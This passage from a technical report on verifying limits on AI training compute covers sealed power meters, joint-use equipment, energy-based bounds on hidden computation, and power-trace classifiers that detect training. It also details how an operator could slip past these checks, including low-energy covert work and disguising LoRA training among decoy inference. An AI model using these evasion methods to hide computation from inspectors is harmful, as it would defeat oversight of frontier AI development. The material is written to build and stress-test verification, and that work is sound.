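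The inspectorate can keep repairs short by replacing the whole meter. The IAEA already services one battery-powered neutron detector this way, swapping the unit for a freshly charged one. Technicians then don't have to open a live instrument in front of the operator's staff, and the laboratory can examine the old meter properly. But the IAEA cannot use data from an instrument after someone has compromised a security-critical part, so the site also needs a second meter that keeps recording during repairs. Tolk and colleagues require a written plan for restoring trust in a system after a possible breach.

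After permanently removing a meter, inspectors should carry it back under seal and repeat the original calibration before anyone adjusts it. If it reads 1% low and its accuracy class allows an error of only 0.2%, they must decide whether to correct months of readings. They should also erase and revoke the signing key, so that nobody who obtains the old meter can sign new data with it.

### Sharing an instrument with the operator

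Doing all this for a separate set of meters is expensive, and the operator probably already has meters on the same cables. Nuclear plants have the same overlap. Under the 1972 template, the IAEA is to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Tolk and Zendel cite this provision in favor of joint-use equipment.

They list several other advantages of sharing instruments. It may give the IAEA data that it could not obtain with its own instruments. It also spreads the costs, makes inspections less burdensome for the operator and reduces radiation exposure, though this last benefit would not apply in a data center. They say sharing may be the only way for the IAEA to meet its goals at large automated plants. One shared instrument in use is a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder in a processing area. The operator owns the network,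 and the IAEA adds its own authentication measures.

Sharing an instrument with the operator casts doubt on the agency's independence and can make it hard to ensure that the data are authentic. Operators who know an instrument's exact performance, or see its data directly, may find it easier to defeat. The added protection a shared instrument needs can cost more than a separate instrument.

The IAEA therefore requires a formal joint-use arrangement, which the head of its safeguards department must approve. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists the possible parties as the IAEA, regional and national authorities, and the plant operator. The agency studies the vulnerabilities of any new instrument, then studies them again in the planned arrangement. If the equipment falls short of a requirement, the parties must agree on extra measures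 to compensate.

Tolk and colleagues describe how sealing an instrument affects the operator. Once the IAEA has sealed it, the operator's staff may touch it only with an inspector present. If its security-critical parts break, the operator has to wait for IAEA personnel to repair them, but avoids the cost of maintaining them. Software updates need approval and may require another vulnerability study. Inspectors who check the seals need escorts and sometimes scaffolding, and their visits may interrupt work.

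The operator may also have to wait for its own data. Tolk and Zendel say the agency should not share measurements until the operator has made its declaration, because the operator could otherwise adjust it to exploit measurement errors. If the operator of the imaginary data center knew that the site meter read 0.2% low, it could declare 20 kilowatts less than it used and run about 20 accelerators on the undeclared power. But data centers use power readings to avoid overloading circuits, so they cannot wait until the end of the month for them. Tolk and colleagues say joint use may be unsuitable when such a delay causes serious problems.

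These burdens also give designers a reason to reduce visits. Tolk and colleagues recommend signing data as close to the sensor as possible, which leaves less conduit to inspect, and using electronic tamper detection instead of surfaces that someone must examine. Remote software updates would save further visits if the operator allowed them. Tolk and colleagues also note that operators benefit from authentication, because false data from an unprotected system could put an honest plant under suspicion.

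### A branch from the operator's meter

One option between a separate meter and a fully shared one is for the operator to keep its own meter and use the readings immediately, while a small device on the signal line makes a signed copy for the inspectorate. This works only if the copy is exact and the device does not disturb the original signal.

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and two departments of the European Commission developed such a device for nuclear plants. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists what operators and inspectors require of it. Operators want a device that cannot send anything into their system, does not affect that system if the device loses power, and is easy to bypass. Inspectors want complete, accurate and confidential data that they can authenticate and interpret.

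Sandia sent simulated instrument data through prototypes at various speeds and compared the output with the input byte by byte. The prototypes passed every test after the team fixed several software bugs. In theory, the device could still occasionally misread a bit because its clock and the instrument's clock drift apart. The team never saw this happen in several months of testing, but the device could not correct such an error because the designers had made it unable to ask for a repeat, to protect the operator's signal.

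The branch also cannot prove that the operator's instrument is correct. If someone has tampered with the sensor, the inspectorate receives an exact, signed copy of a false reading. The branch should therefore sit as close to the sensor as possible, though operators may not accept the best position. For a trial at the Springfields fuel plant in Britain, Thomas and colleagues planned to copy data from a barcode reader and a scale for uranium cylinders. The scale sent weights continuously to a control unit, but the agreed branch point was after that unit, so the inspectors would receive a weight only when the plant's system requested one.

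Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, accordingly describe the branch as a complement to the inspectorate's own instruments. The branch could work well at rack level in a data center. The imaginary site has 626 rack feeds, and many operators already meter such feeds. The inspectorate could copy those readings and check their totals against its own sealed hall meters. This check would reveal a falsely low total for the hall, though an operator could still attribute one rack's consumption to another.

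### The host's fear of the device

The operator and its government have their own reasons to distrust a sealed box from abroad. Two U.S. national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, developed the monitor that Iran accepted at Natanz, then transferred it to the IAEA, according to the U.S. nuclear security agency NNSA (2016). *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA then built its own field version from the prototypes. A host might find the IAEA's role reassuring, but it could still want to look inside the box.

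A meter in a data center could contain a hidden radio, or sample the current fast enough to reveal details of the operator's AI models. It could also interrupt the power, by design or by accident. A clamp around a cable is safer in this respect than a shunt, which carries the whole current and would cut the supply if it failed open, but disconnecting a current transformer's output under load can produce dangerous voltages. The host's engineers would want to test several units themselves before allowing any near a live feed.

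Joint inspection of the design would let both sides examine the circuit drawings, component list and source code. The IAEA's vulnerability studies already assume an adversary who knows everything except the passwords and secret keys. An inspectorate that designs its meter for this adversary can publish the circuit and keep secret only the keys and each unit's small calibration errors. Keeping the calibration errors secret also addresses the warning that shared instruments are easier to defeat when the operator knows exactly how they perform.

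A one-way connection reduces the risk of sabotage by remote command. An optical fiber with a transmitter at the meter and only a receiver at the other end cannot carry commands back to the meter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a related approach for recording the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and contain no processor that either side would have to trust. However, the inspectorate cannot update a one-way meter remotely or send it a random number to sign, so it has to judge whether messages are current from their timestamps and sequence numbers.

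The host may also want to know what the meter sends but cannot read encrypted messages, while Tolk and Zendel treat unencrypted data as already shared. The inspectorate could encrypt the readings during the month, leave copies of the encrypted readings at the site, and release that month's decryption key after the operator files its declaration. The host could then confirm that the messages contained only what the agreement allows. The IAEA did something similar in 2009, when it automated the release of some monitoring data to states after they submit their declarations.

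Finally, the host can choose some of the meters at random and take them apart. Suppose the inspectorate brings 22 identical meters for the 11 positions on the site and hall feeds, and the host dismantles 11. If one of the 22 contains a spying device, the host has a 50% chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of missing all of them is

(11/22) × (10/21) × (9/20) = 0.107,

so the host finds at least one about 89% of the time, provided that it can recognize the device. A secret installed in every unit would be very risky for the inspectorate. The choice must be random for both sides. Each could write down a number in secret, reveal it at the same time as the other, and use the sum to select the units. Until then, neither side should be alone with the meters. The dismantled ones should never go into service, because the host could have altered them.

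### Acceptance checklist

An inspectorate could use the following checks to decide whether to accept a meter's readings.

| Stage | Accept the meter if | Signs of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An outside team has tried to defeat the meter, sensors and seals together | Known weaknesses without a fix |
| Manufacture and selection | Randomly chosen units match the approved drawings and firmware | An extra component or different code |
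| Delivery | The shipping seals are intact and the meter signs a new random number | A damaged seal or invalid signature |
| Installation | Inspectors saw every conductor pass through the correct sensor | Negative power on one conductor |
| Calibration | It agrees with the inspectorate's reference at several loads | A change since the laboratory test |
| Sealing | Two different indicators protect the enclosure, including the sensors and raw-signal cables | Scratches, altered markings or a logged opening |
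| Signing | Each message includes the time, meter identity and a running number | Missing or repeated numbers |
| Transmission | The host can confirm that no commands travel inward | Messages of unexpected size or timing |
| Health checks | A report arrives every night | Silence, clock errors or repeated power failures |
| Repair | Only the inspectorate's staff open the meter, and a second one keeps recording | An opening without a matching visit |
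| Removal | The final calibration is within the permitted error | Drift that nobody can explain |

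## Working out how much computation ran from the energy used

Even if the inspectorate's meter passes all these checks and its readings are exact, the inspectorate knows only how much energy a chip used over a day or a month. It still has to convert that energy into a number of operations, and the operator controls the conversion rate. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation could not be ruled out even with a perfect power meter. For one common accelerator, their worst-case figure was more than the chip could do in the same time at full speed in its declared number format.

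### The power model

Their model splits a chip's power into two parts:

P = rF + P₀.

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy used per operation. P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power that does not depend on how much the chip computes, such as leakage through idle transistors and the power for cooling.

The value of r comes from the physics of switching. Circuits use power αCV²f when they switch, where C is the capacitance of the chip's logic (the charge it stores per volt), α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of cycles per second. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = Nf, and dividing the switching power by F gives

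r = αCV² / N.

The clock speed f cancels out of the energy per operation because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. A faster clock changes the energy per operation only if it also needs a higher voltage.

Suppose a chip draws a steady 400 W, of which 100 W is overhead. The remaining 300 W supplies 300 joules each second, enough for 150 trillion operations at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each or 300 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The power draw is the same in both cases, so a verifier could not distinguish them even with a month of readings.

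Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the hardware executes. Estimates of training computation often include only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. The hardware can execute more than these, for example when a program recalculates results to save memory, so even a perfect hardware count might differ from the number that a rule limits.

### What changes the energy per operation

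Number format has the largest effect on how much energy each operation uses. AI chips can store a number in 32 bits (fp32), 16 bits (fp16 or bf16), 8 bits (fp8, or int8 for whole numbers) or fewer. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and the chip can process more of them per cycle. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation on an NVIDIA A100 used 13.5 times as much energy in fp32 as in int8 when only the format changed.

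An operator can sometimes change the number format without changing the result. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a method that imitates fp32 multiplication using nine bf16 multiplications. On NVIDIA's GB200, it delivered about 40% more useful arithmetic per joule than ordinary fp32 for all but small matrices, even though the hardware did several times as many multiplications.

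The energy a computation uses depends partly on its data, because a circuit uses switching energy only when its bits change. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100. The chip drew about 239 W when all entries in a matrix were the same and 398 W when they were random, even though the random case ran 4% slower. Matrices that were half zeros, spread evenly among random values, drew as much power as fully random ones, because the bits still changed from one entry to the next. Gregersen and colleagues later found differences approaching 40% in similar tests, according to the review in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). The running time barely changed in the Gregersen group's main A100 tests, so timing the job would not have revealed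 the difference.

In the formula, the energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the A100's clock, so they did not measure this effect. They assume that voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction, which makes the energy per operation at the highest voltage (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5, times that at the lowest.

Memory use affects the energy per operation because moving a number also takes energy. Fetching it from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. In the A100 tests, memory use changed the energy per operation by only 4%, because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. The effect would be larger for jobs that reuse their data less. In the MI210 runs described earlier, the total energy per useful operation differed by a factor of about 18.

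Many AI chips also run at a power limit, which makes the power reading even less informative. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) rewrote a matrix multiplication for NVIDIA's B200 so that it moved less data. The new version used 5.6% less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library. The chip raises its clock speed until it reaches its 1,000 W limit, so the new version also finished 5.2% sooner. If the operator ran each version continuously, a meter would show about 1,000 W for both.

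### How much work can the trace hide?

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of covert computation that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period at its full rated speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.3, the operator could have hidden as much as 30% of that capacity.

Besides a perfect meter, they grant the inspectorate one more assumption, that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this.

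The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_max | Operations the chip could do in the period at its rated peak in the declared format |
| h | Declared work as a share of C_max |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation |
| r_cov | Lowest possible energy per covert operation |
| ΔE₀ | Gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy for the period |
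| γ | Rated peak in the covert work's format divided by the peak in the declared format |

The total energy is the sum of the energy used by declared work, covert work and overhead. The inspectorate raises an alarm only if this total exceeds what honest work could have used. Since it does not know the true energy per operation, it has to allow for the declared work using r_hi per operation and for the highest plausible overhead.

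An operator that wants to cheat runs the declared work at r_lo instead, and keeps the overhead as low as possible. This saves (r_hi − r_lo) joules on each of the hC_max declared operations, plus ΔE₀. It can spend the savings on covert operations at r_cov each without exceeding the alarm level. Dividing the savings by r_cov and then by C_max gives the energy cap:

β ≤ h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov C_max).

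More declared work gives the operator more energy to save, so this cap rises with h.

The covert work also needs time on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the covert work uses a faster format, the chip can do γ times as many operations in that time, so the capacity cap is

β ≤ γ(1 − h).

This cap falls as h rises, and β is the smaller of the two caps. The operator chooses h, so the inspectorate has to assume the value of h at which the two caps are equal.

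Suppose (r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov is 1.5, the overhead term is 0.1 and γ is 2. The energy cap is then 1.5h + 0.1 and the capacity cap is 2(1 − h). The two caps are equal at h = 1.9/3.5, or about 0.54, where β is about 0.91. If the declared work took up 20% of capacity, the energy cap would limit covert work to 0.4. At 90%, the capacity cap would limit it to 0.2.

β can exceed 1 when γ is greater than 1, because the chip does more operations per second in the covert format than in the declared one. Newer chips allow larger values of γ. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports about 1,926 trillion operations per second on the B200 in bf16 and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit format, a ratio of 4. Changing γ to 4 in the illustration, and nothing else, raises β to 1.16. Covert work that needs more precision than 4 bits could not use this advantage.

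### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an A100. To find the energy per declared operation, they ran one size of matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data pattern and memory use. The results ranged from 0.79 pJ to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of 25. They assume that the inspectorate can confirm the declared format, which narrows the range considerably. For fp16, r_lo was 1.10 pJ and r_hi was 2.19 pJ.

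The idle chip's overhead ranged from 63 W before any program had started to 96 W just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% measurement error widened the gap between these extremes from 33 W to 41 W.

r_cov was found by running a fixed amount of declared work in a 10-second window, adding increasing amounts of covert work and measuring how much the total energy rose. This excludes the overhead energy, which the chip would have used anyway. Each extra int8 operation used at least 0.51 pJ and each extra fp16 operation at least 0.76 pJ.

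If the declared work runs in fp16 and the covert work runs in int8, γ is 2 and β is 1.16 in the worst case, when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. If the covert work must also run in fp16, β falls to 0.66.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive covert work, and perhaps no real schedule can achieve all three at once. It also uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds. With the speeds that the team's own programs reached, β would be 0.91.

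An experiment tested a schedule designed to deceive the meter. An honest run did a fixed number of fp16 multiplications on data that took a lot of energy to process. A cheating run did the same number on data that took less energy and filled the spare time with int8 work. In one comparison, the honest run used 1,291 joules and the cheating run 1,279, although the cheating run had also done covert work equal to 19% of the chip's capacity. The largest amount of covert work that passed the test was 41% of capacity, with declared work at about 22%. The formula gives an upper limit of 72% for covert work at that level of declared work.

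The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, at least for a meter combined with a check of the number format. But the covert operations in the successful schedule used only about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing. When the team ran part of a real language model in int8, each operation used at least 2.53 pJ. At that rate, the energy that was enough to hide 41% of the chip's capacity would be enough to hide only about 9%. The experiment proves that the meter cannot count operations reliably, but does not show that an operator could hide useful training on the same scale.

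### Tightening the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then add conditions one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it.

| Added condition | Effect | What it requires | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | fp16 range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | Proof that the declared work ran in fp16 | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and memory use observed | Removes two sources of variation | Locked clocks, signed clock readings or an outside sensor | Not estimated |
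| Declared work re-executed | Range shrinks to about 0.05 pJ | The operator discloses enough to repeat the work | 0.34 |
| Covert work resembles the tested language model | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | A justified assumption about what the operator would hide | 0.071 |
| Chip in use throughout | Overhead gap falls from 41 to 31 W | Evidence that the chip never cooled to its resting state | 0.059 |

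Re-execution means running the declared work again on hardware that the inspectorate trusts and measuring its energy there. This prevents the operator from running the work on data that takes little energy to process while the inspectorate allows for data that takes more. But the measurement applies to the original run only if the inspectorate knows the original clock speed, because the operator could have run the same work at a lower voltage. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1, and re-execution adds almost nothing to the format check.

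Every figure below 1 in the table thus depends on observing the clock. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing it is ready for use. The chip could sign its clock readings, but then the inspectorate would have to trust the chipmaker. The operator could agree to lock the clocks at a fixed speed, but it would then be less able to save power or speed up urgent jobs. The inspectorate would also still have to check the lock. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. This would keep the external measurement independent, but Kimpson and colleagues leave it to future work.

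The trusted hardware also has to behave like the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, so the team allows a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation. The team did not test other models or cooling systems. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, the team's figure for chips from different makers, β would be 0.54 instead of 0.34. Liu and colleagues also had to recalibrate their energy model for each card, even when the cards were the same model.

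Scher and Thiergart say that re-execution would require the operator to report enough about a job for someone else to reproduce it, which could mean handing over the code, the data and the model. They propose repeating the work in a data center that both sides trust and disclosing only whether it matches the declaration. Building such a data center might require new hardware or very strict security, because in some scenarios the information handed over would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

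Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work and check that the results are approximately the same. This shows that the declared program produces the declared results, but the operator might have found an easier way to produce a convincing record, for example by joining segments of different training runs and presenting them as one. The inspectorate therefore also needs rules that make false records impractical. One such rule limits how much computation the operator could have used for the forgery, and enforcing it requires an account of the site's total computation. The two methods partly depend on each other, because the power bound assumes that the declared work ran, and the check that it ran relies on a limit on total computation.

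Network records could connect the repeated work to the original machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes that the inspectorate store a timestamped hash of all data entering and leaving the cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic, so an invented job would have to match records made before the inspectorate chose which parts to check.

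The last two rows of the table require less of the operator but depend on more assumptions about it. The value of 2.53 pJ comes from two versions of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, processing real text. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy, and an operator that found a useful kind of computation that used less could hide more than the table suggests. Serious training is unlikely to run in int8. If the inspectorate therefore assumes only that the covert work is in fp16, β with re-execution is 0.23.

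Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted measurement of each chip's overhead would cut that figure to about 0.03. A meter outside the server would probably do worse, because its reading also includes power conversion and perhaps cooling.

Even a β of 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden work in a large data center. At the H100's peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the imaginary site's 10,000 accelerators can together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Hidden work at 5.9% of that rate would reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about ten days. With β at 1.16, it would take 12 hours. These times assume that the A100 results apply to H100s and to a whole site, and neither is established. Kimpson and colleagues call the calculation for many chips an open question, because the operator can choose how to divide the declared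 work among them. They also took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, so an external meter would need its own calibration.

### Estimating computation in ordinary training runs

Experiments on ordinary workloads have given much more encouraging results. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an estimator for a small single-board computer with a built-in GPU. The researcher calibrated it on 14 small training workloads, tested it on 7 others, and repeated this with 200 random divisions of the 21 workloads. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions the error exceeded 10% on at least one test workload.

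In 2026, the same researcher built a larger version with two V100s (an older data-center GPU) joined by NVLink. A script trained small language models on random text in 88 configurations that varied the models' size and shape, the text length and the batch size. Every configuration used fp16 and kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. A software tool calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes.

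The basic estimator takes the energy used above idle, subtracts estimates for fixed overhead, memory traffic and NVLink traffic, and divides the rest by an energy per operation learned from the calibration runs. Its median error on new configurations was 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, so including the traffic readings made the estimate slightly worse. A small neural network that used all the signals had the lowest median error, at 10.4%.

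The success of the power-only version suggests that a simple meter could be used to estimate the computation in ordinary training runs fairly well. But the experiment took its power readings from nvidia-smi, twice a second, not from an external meter. An operator could falsify nvidia-smi readings, and a sealed rack meter would also measure the power used by the rest of each server, which this experiment excluded.

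The researcher then tried to make the estimates wrong by changing the workload, without falsifying the readings or using more than twice the normal GPU time. Pauses in a training run made the monitoring program count one job as four, which would matter if a rule applied to each run separately. Limiting the GPUs' power had no clear effect on the error, but unusual model shapes and batch sizes increased it. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.69 × 10²⁴ operations would appear to be at the 10²⁴ limit.

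This 41% is a share of the computation that ran, while the 0.41 in the A100 experiment is a share of the chip's capacity, so the match is a coincidence. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary workloads but also the easiest to fool. Since one person designed both the estimator and the attacks, a separate team with more time might find better attacks. However, the researcher did not check whether the most deceptive settings could train a useful model.

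### Small average errors and a weak bound

The V100 estimator's small average error is consistent with the A100's large β. The 88 configurations used the same number format and kind of data, and none of the original workloads was meant to deceive. The energy per operation therefore varied little, and a single learned value worked well for most configurations. To calculate β, Kimpson and colleagues instead looked for the combination of conditions that would most help a cheating operator, however unusual.

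The A100 measurements show that an estimator can be fairly accurate on ordinary jobs but miss much of the computation when an operator lowers the energy used per operation. Ignoring overhead, suppose the estimator assumes 1.65 pJ per operation, the middle of the fp16 range. If ordinary jobs use between 1.5 and 1.8 pJ, its errors stay within about 10%. If an operator reduces the energy to 1.10 pJ, the estimator misses a third of the operations. It counts only about three in ten covert int8 operations, which use 0.51 pJ each.

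Averaging over many jobs would not solve this problem. An honest operator's jobs sometimes use more energy than expected and sometimes less, so the errors partly cancel, but a cheating operator would push every error in the same direction.

More detailed models of the chip help mainly when the inspectorate can trust their inputs. On the B200, Liu and colleagues found that assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25%, even on programs not designed to mislead. Their own model reduced these to 0.7% and 2.4%, but it needs detailed counts of arithmetic and data movement from inside the chip, which in an inspection would come from telemetry the operator controls.

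An inspectorate could still use a simple estimator to decide which jobs to examine first. If a declared training run used twice the expected energy, the inspectorate would have good reason to ask for re-execution. A normal result would not prove that nothing was hidden, so the inspectorate would need to rely on β for that. Kimpson and colleagues' calculation uses only total energy. They expect that data on how power changes over time could narrow the bound, because real chips cannot change their power draw arbitrarily.

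## Telling training from other work at a single chip

Second-to-second changes in a chip's power draw often show whether it is training a model or answering users' questions, which a monthly energy total does not. Three studies from 2026 used these changes to detect training on single chips, and each caught well over 90% of the training that nobody had tried to hide. The researchers then tried to hide training from their own detectors. Those attempts matter most to an inspectorate, because a cheating operator would also try to hide training.

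### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update. For three of the larger models that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, a complete cycle covering two or three batches took just over a second. The current drops briefly during each update. Inference has no updates and runs in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the user's prompt and is limited by the speed of the arithmetic circuits. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, at a rate limited by memory speed.

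Chips that train together also have to wait for one another. Each processes a different part of the data, and they combine their results before starting the next step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in data centers, a large training cluster can cut its power draw by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the pattern in eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Their power resembled a square wave, dropping regularly in all eight when they synchronized. Inference servers handle unrelated requests, so they are less likely to pause together.

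A program can measure how regular such a pattern is. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, does so with spectral entropy. The program separates the variation in power into K frequencies and calculates the share p_k at each one. Spectral entropy is then

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K.

H is 0 if all the variation is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly over all frequencies. A training run with steady steps should therefore have a lower H than a server whose requests arrive at irregular times.

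Average power is a poor guide to whether a chip is training, because a busy inference server can draw as much power as a training run. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because of the backward pass, but an inspectorate cannot use this difference without knowing how many tokens the chip processed. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, meaning the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. For 101 of them, the intensity was within the range typical of training. A detector therefore needs to look at how the readings change over time.

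### Recognizing undisguised training

Rahman and Tajdari collected their nine NVML readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. They recorded 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the readings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features of each window, including average power, the rate at which memory use grew, and how closely each signal repeated itself after a few seconds.

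The classifier uses two random forests, which are sets of decision trees that each examine some of the features and then vote. The first forest decides whether the work is AI, and the second decides whether AI work is training. The second does not use the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which an operator could adjust to make training look like inference. The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. Its false-positive rate, the share of windows of other work that it labeled as training, was 3.06%. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

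The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% for every model. Classifiers that learned from only one GPU model did much worse, and those that learned from consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-center chips. An inspectorate would therefore need recordings from a range of chips, but not from every chip on the market.

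Gargiulo and Kulp used one signal, electric current, instead of nine. They put a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. The recordings cover 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Their random forest uses 30 features, most describing how the current's variation is divided among frequencies. It correctly sorted 97% of recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, even though the models in the test were absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

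Such a high sampling rate was unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, because nearly all the useful variation is below 20,000 cycles a second. The inference recordings were less realistic because they contained only prefill, with the same batch size as training, whereas a real server also spends much of its time on decode.

A detector can also learn from examples of training alone. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a detector fitted only to power telemetry from training Llama models on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, closely resembled the Llama data, while inference and the training of an image-recognition network did not. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Training therefore has recognizable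 features that different language models share. But such a detector is a weak defense against an operator that makes its training look unusual, because it classifies anything unlike ordinary training as other work.

### Disguises and their cost

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on examples of them. They developed 20 families of evasion strategies in total. Some reduced how hard the GPU worked or how much memory it used, some imitated other workloads or mixed training with real inference, and some divided the work among several GPUs. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed one strategy completely. Once it had been trained on examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy every time.

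A real operator might invent a new family, so the more useful test trains the classifier on all but one family and measures how often it detects the one left out. Detection averaged 92.2% over the 20 families and exceeded 90% for 15 of them. It was 59% for training that used the GPU only lightly and 43% for the hardest family, which combined low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with large amounts of inference and was designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked.

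LoRA adapts a finished model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, so its updates are short. An operator building a large new model would probably need full training, which is harder to hide. The fact that LoRA is harder to detect matters more if an agreement also restricts changes to existing models, such as removing their safeguards.

Disguised training was easier to find on several GPUs, where the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it for every family. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between the chips. Their nine readings do not include NVLink traffic, however, so the classifier must have relied on the traffic's indirect effects. The result is encouraging because large training runs need many chips, but the largest test used only eight, all in one server.

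Gargiulo and Kulp recorded four evasion strategies in 680 further traces: breaking up the optimizer update, slowing the work down, mixing training with decoy inference, and mixing LoRA training with decoy inference. When they withheld each strategy in turn, their classifier detected at least 99% of the training disguised by the first three, but between 48% and 88% of the LoRA training mixed with decoy inference. In that case, the optimizer update took up about 1% of the five-second recording, so features calculated over the whole recording hardly changed.

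They therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It calculates the depth of the deepest dip in the signal:

D = 1 − m/M,

where M is the median strength of the signal and m is its lowest average over 20 milliseconds. If the median is 10 units and the lowest average is 3.2, D is 0.68, which was typical of diluted LoRA. The rule labels a recording as training if D exceeds a threshold of between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier, and if the dip consists mostly of low frequencies. The frequency condition excludes ordinary pauses. With this rule, detection rose to at least 98%.

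Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch this disguise, so that figure does not show how well it would work against the next one. They also chose the threshold so that it caused no false alarms in their existing recordings. When they set the threshold using some of the recordings and tested it on others, it caused some false alarms.

All four strategies slowed training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown, the operator lost between 28% and 69% of its normal training throughput. If a disguise reduces throughput by a share p, training takes 1/(1 − p) times as long. The imaginary data center would need 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP without a disguise, 39 hours with a 28% loss, and about 90 hours with a 69% loss. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that an operator might make training look like inference by slowing it by only 20%, which a state could easily accept. The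 tested strategies slowed training more than that and most of them failed, although a skilled team might find strategies that slow it less. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, did not test specially written low-level GPU programs.

Hiding training from one instrument can make it easier to detect with another. On the desktop computer that Rahman and Tajdari connected to a household meter, everything except the GPU drew 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work. Under four families of evasion strategies, it drew 180 to 230 W because disguising the training kept the main processor busy. The meter measured this power, which was missing from the GPU's telemetry.

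### Checking for declared work instead

An inspectorate could check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, instead of trying to detect training as these classifiers do. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors review the operator's code while it does permitted work and record the chip's power draw at the same time. Later, they would check only the power readings, returning to the code if the readings departed from the recorded pattern, or "signature". An operator hiding training would then have to make its power draw match that of one particular job, rather than just look unlike training.

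Kimpson tested this idea on 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe on an H200, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, and Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of these three. An isolation forest repeatedly divides the recordings at random. An unusual recording separates from the others after fewer divisions, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of a separate set of declared-work recordings stayed below.

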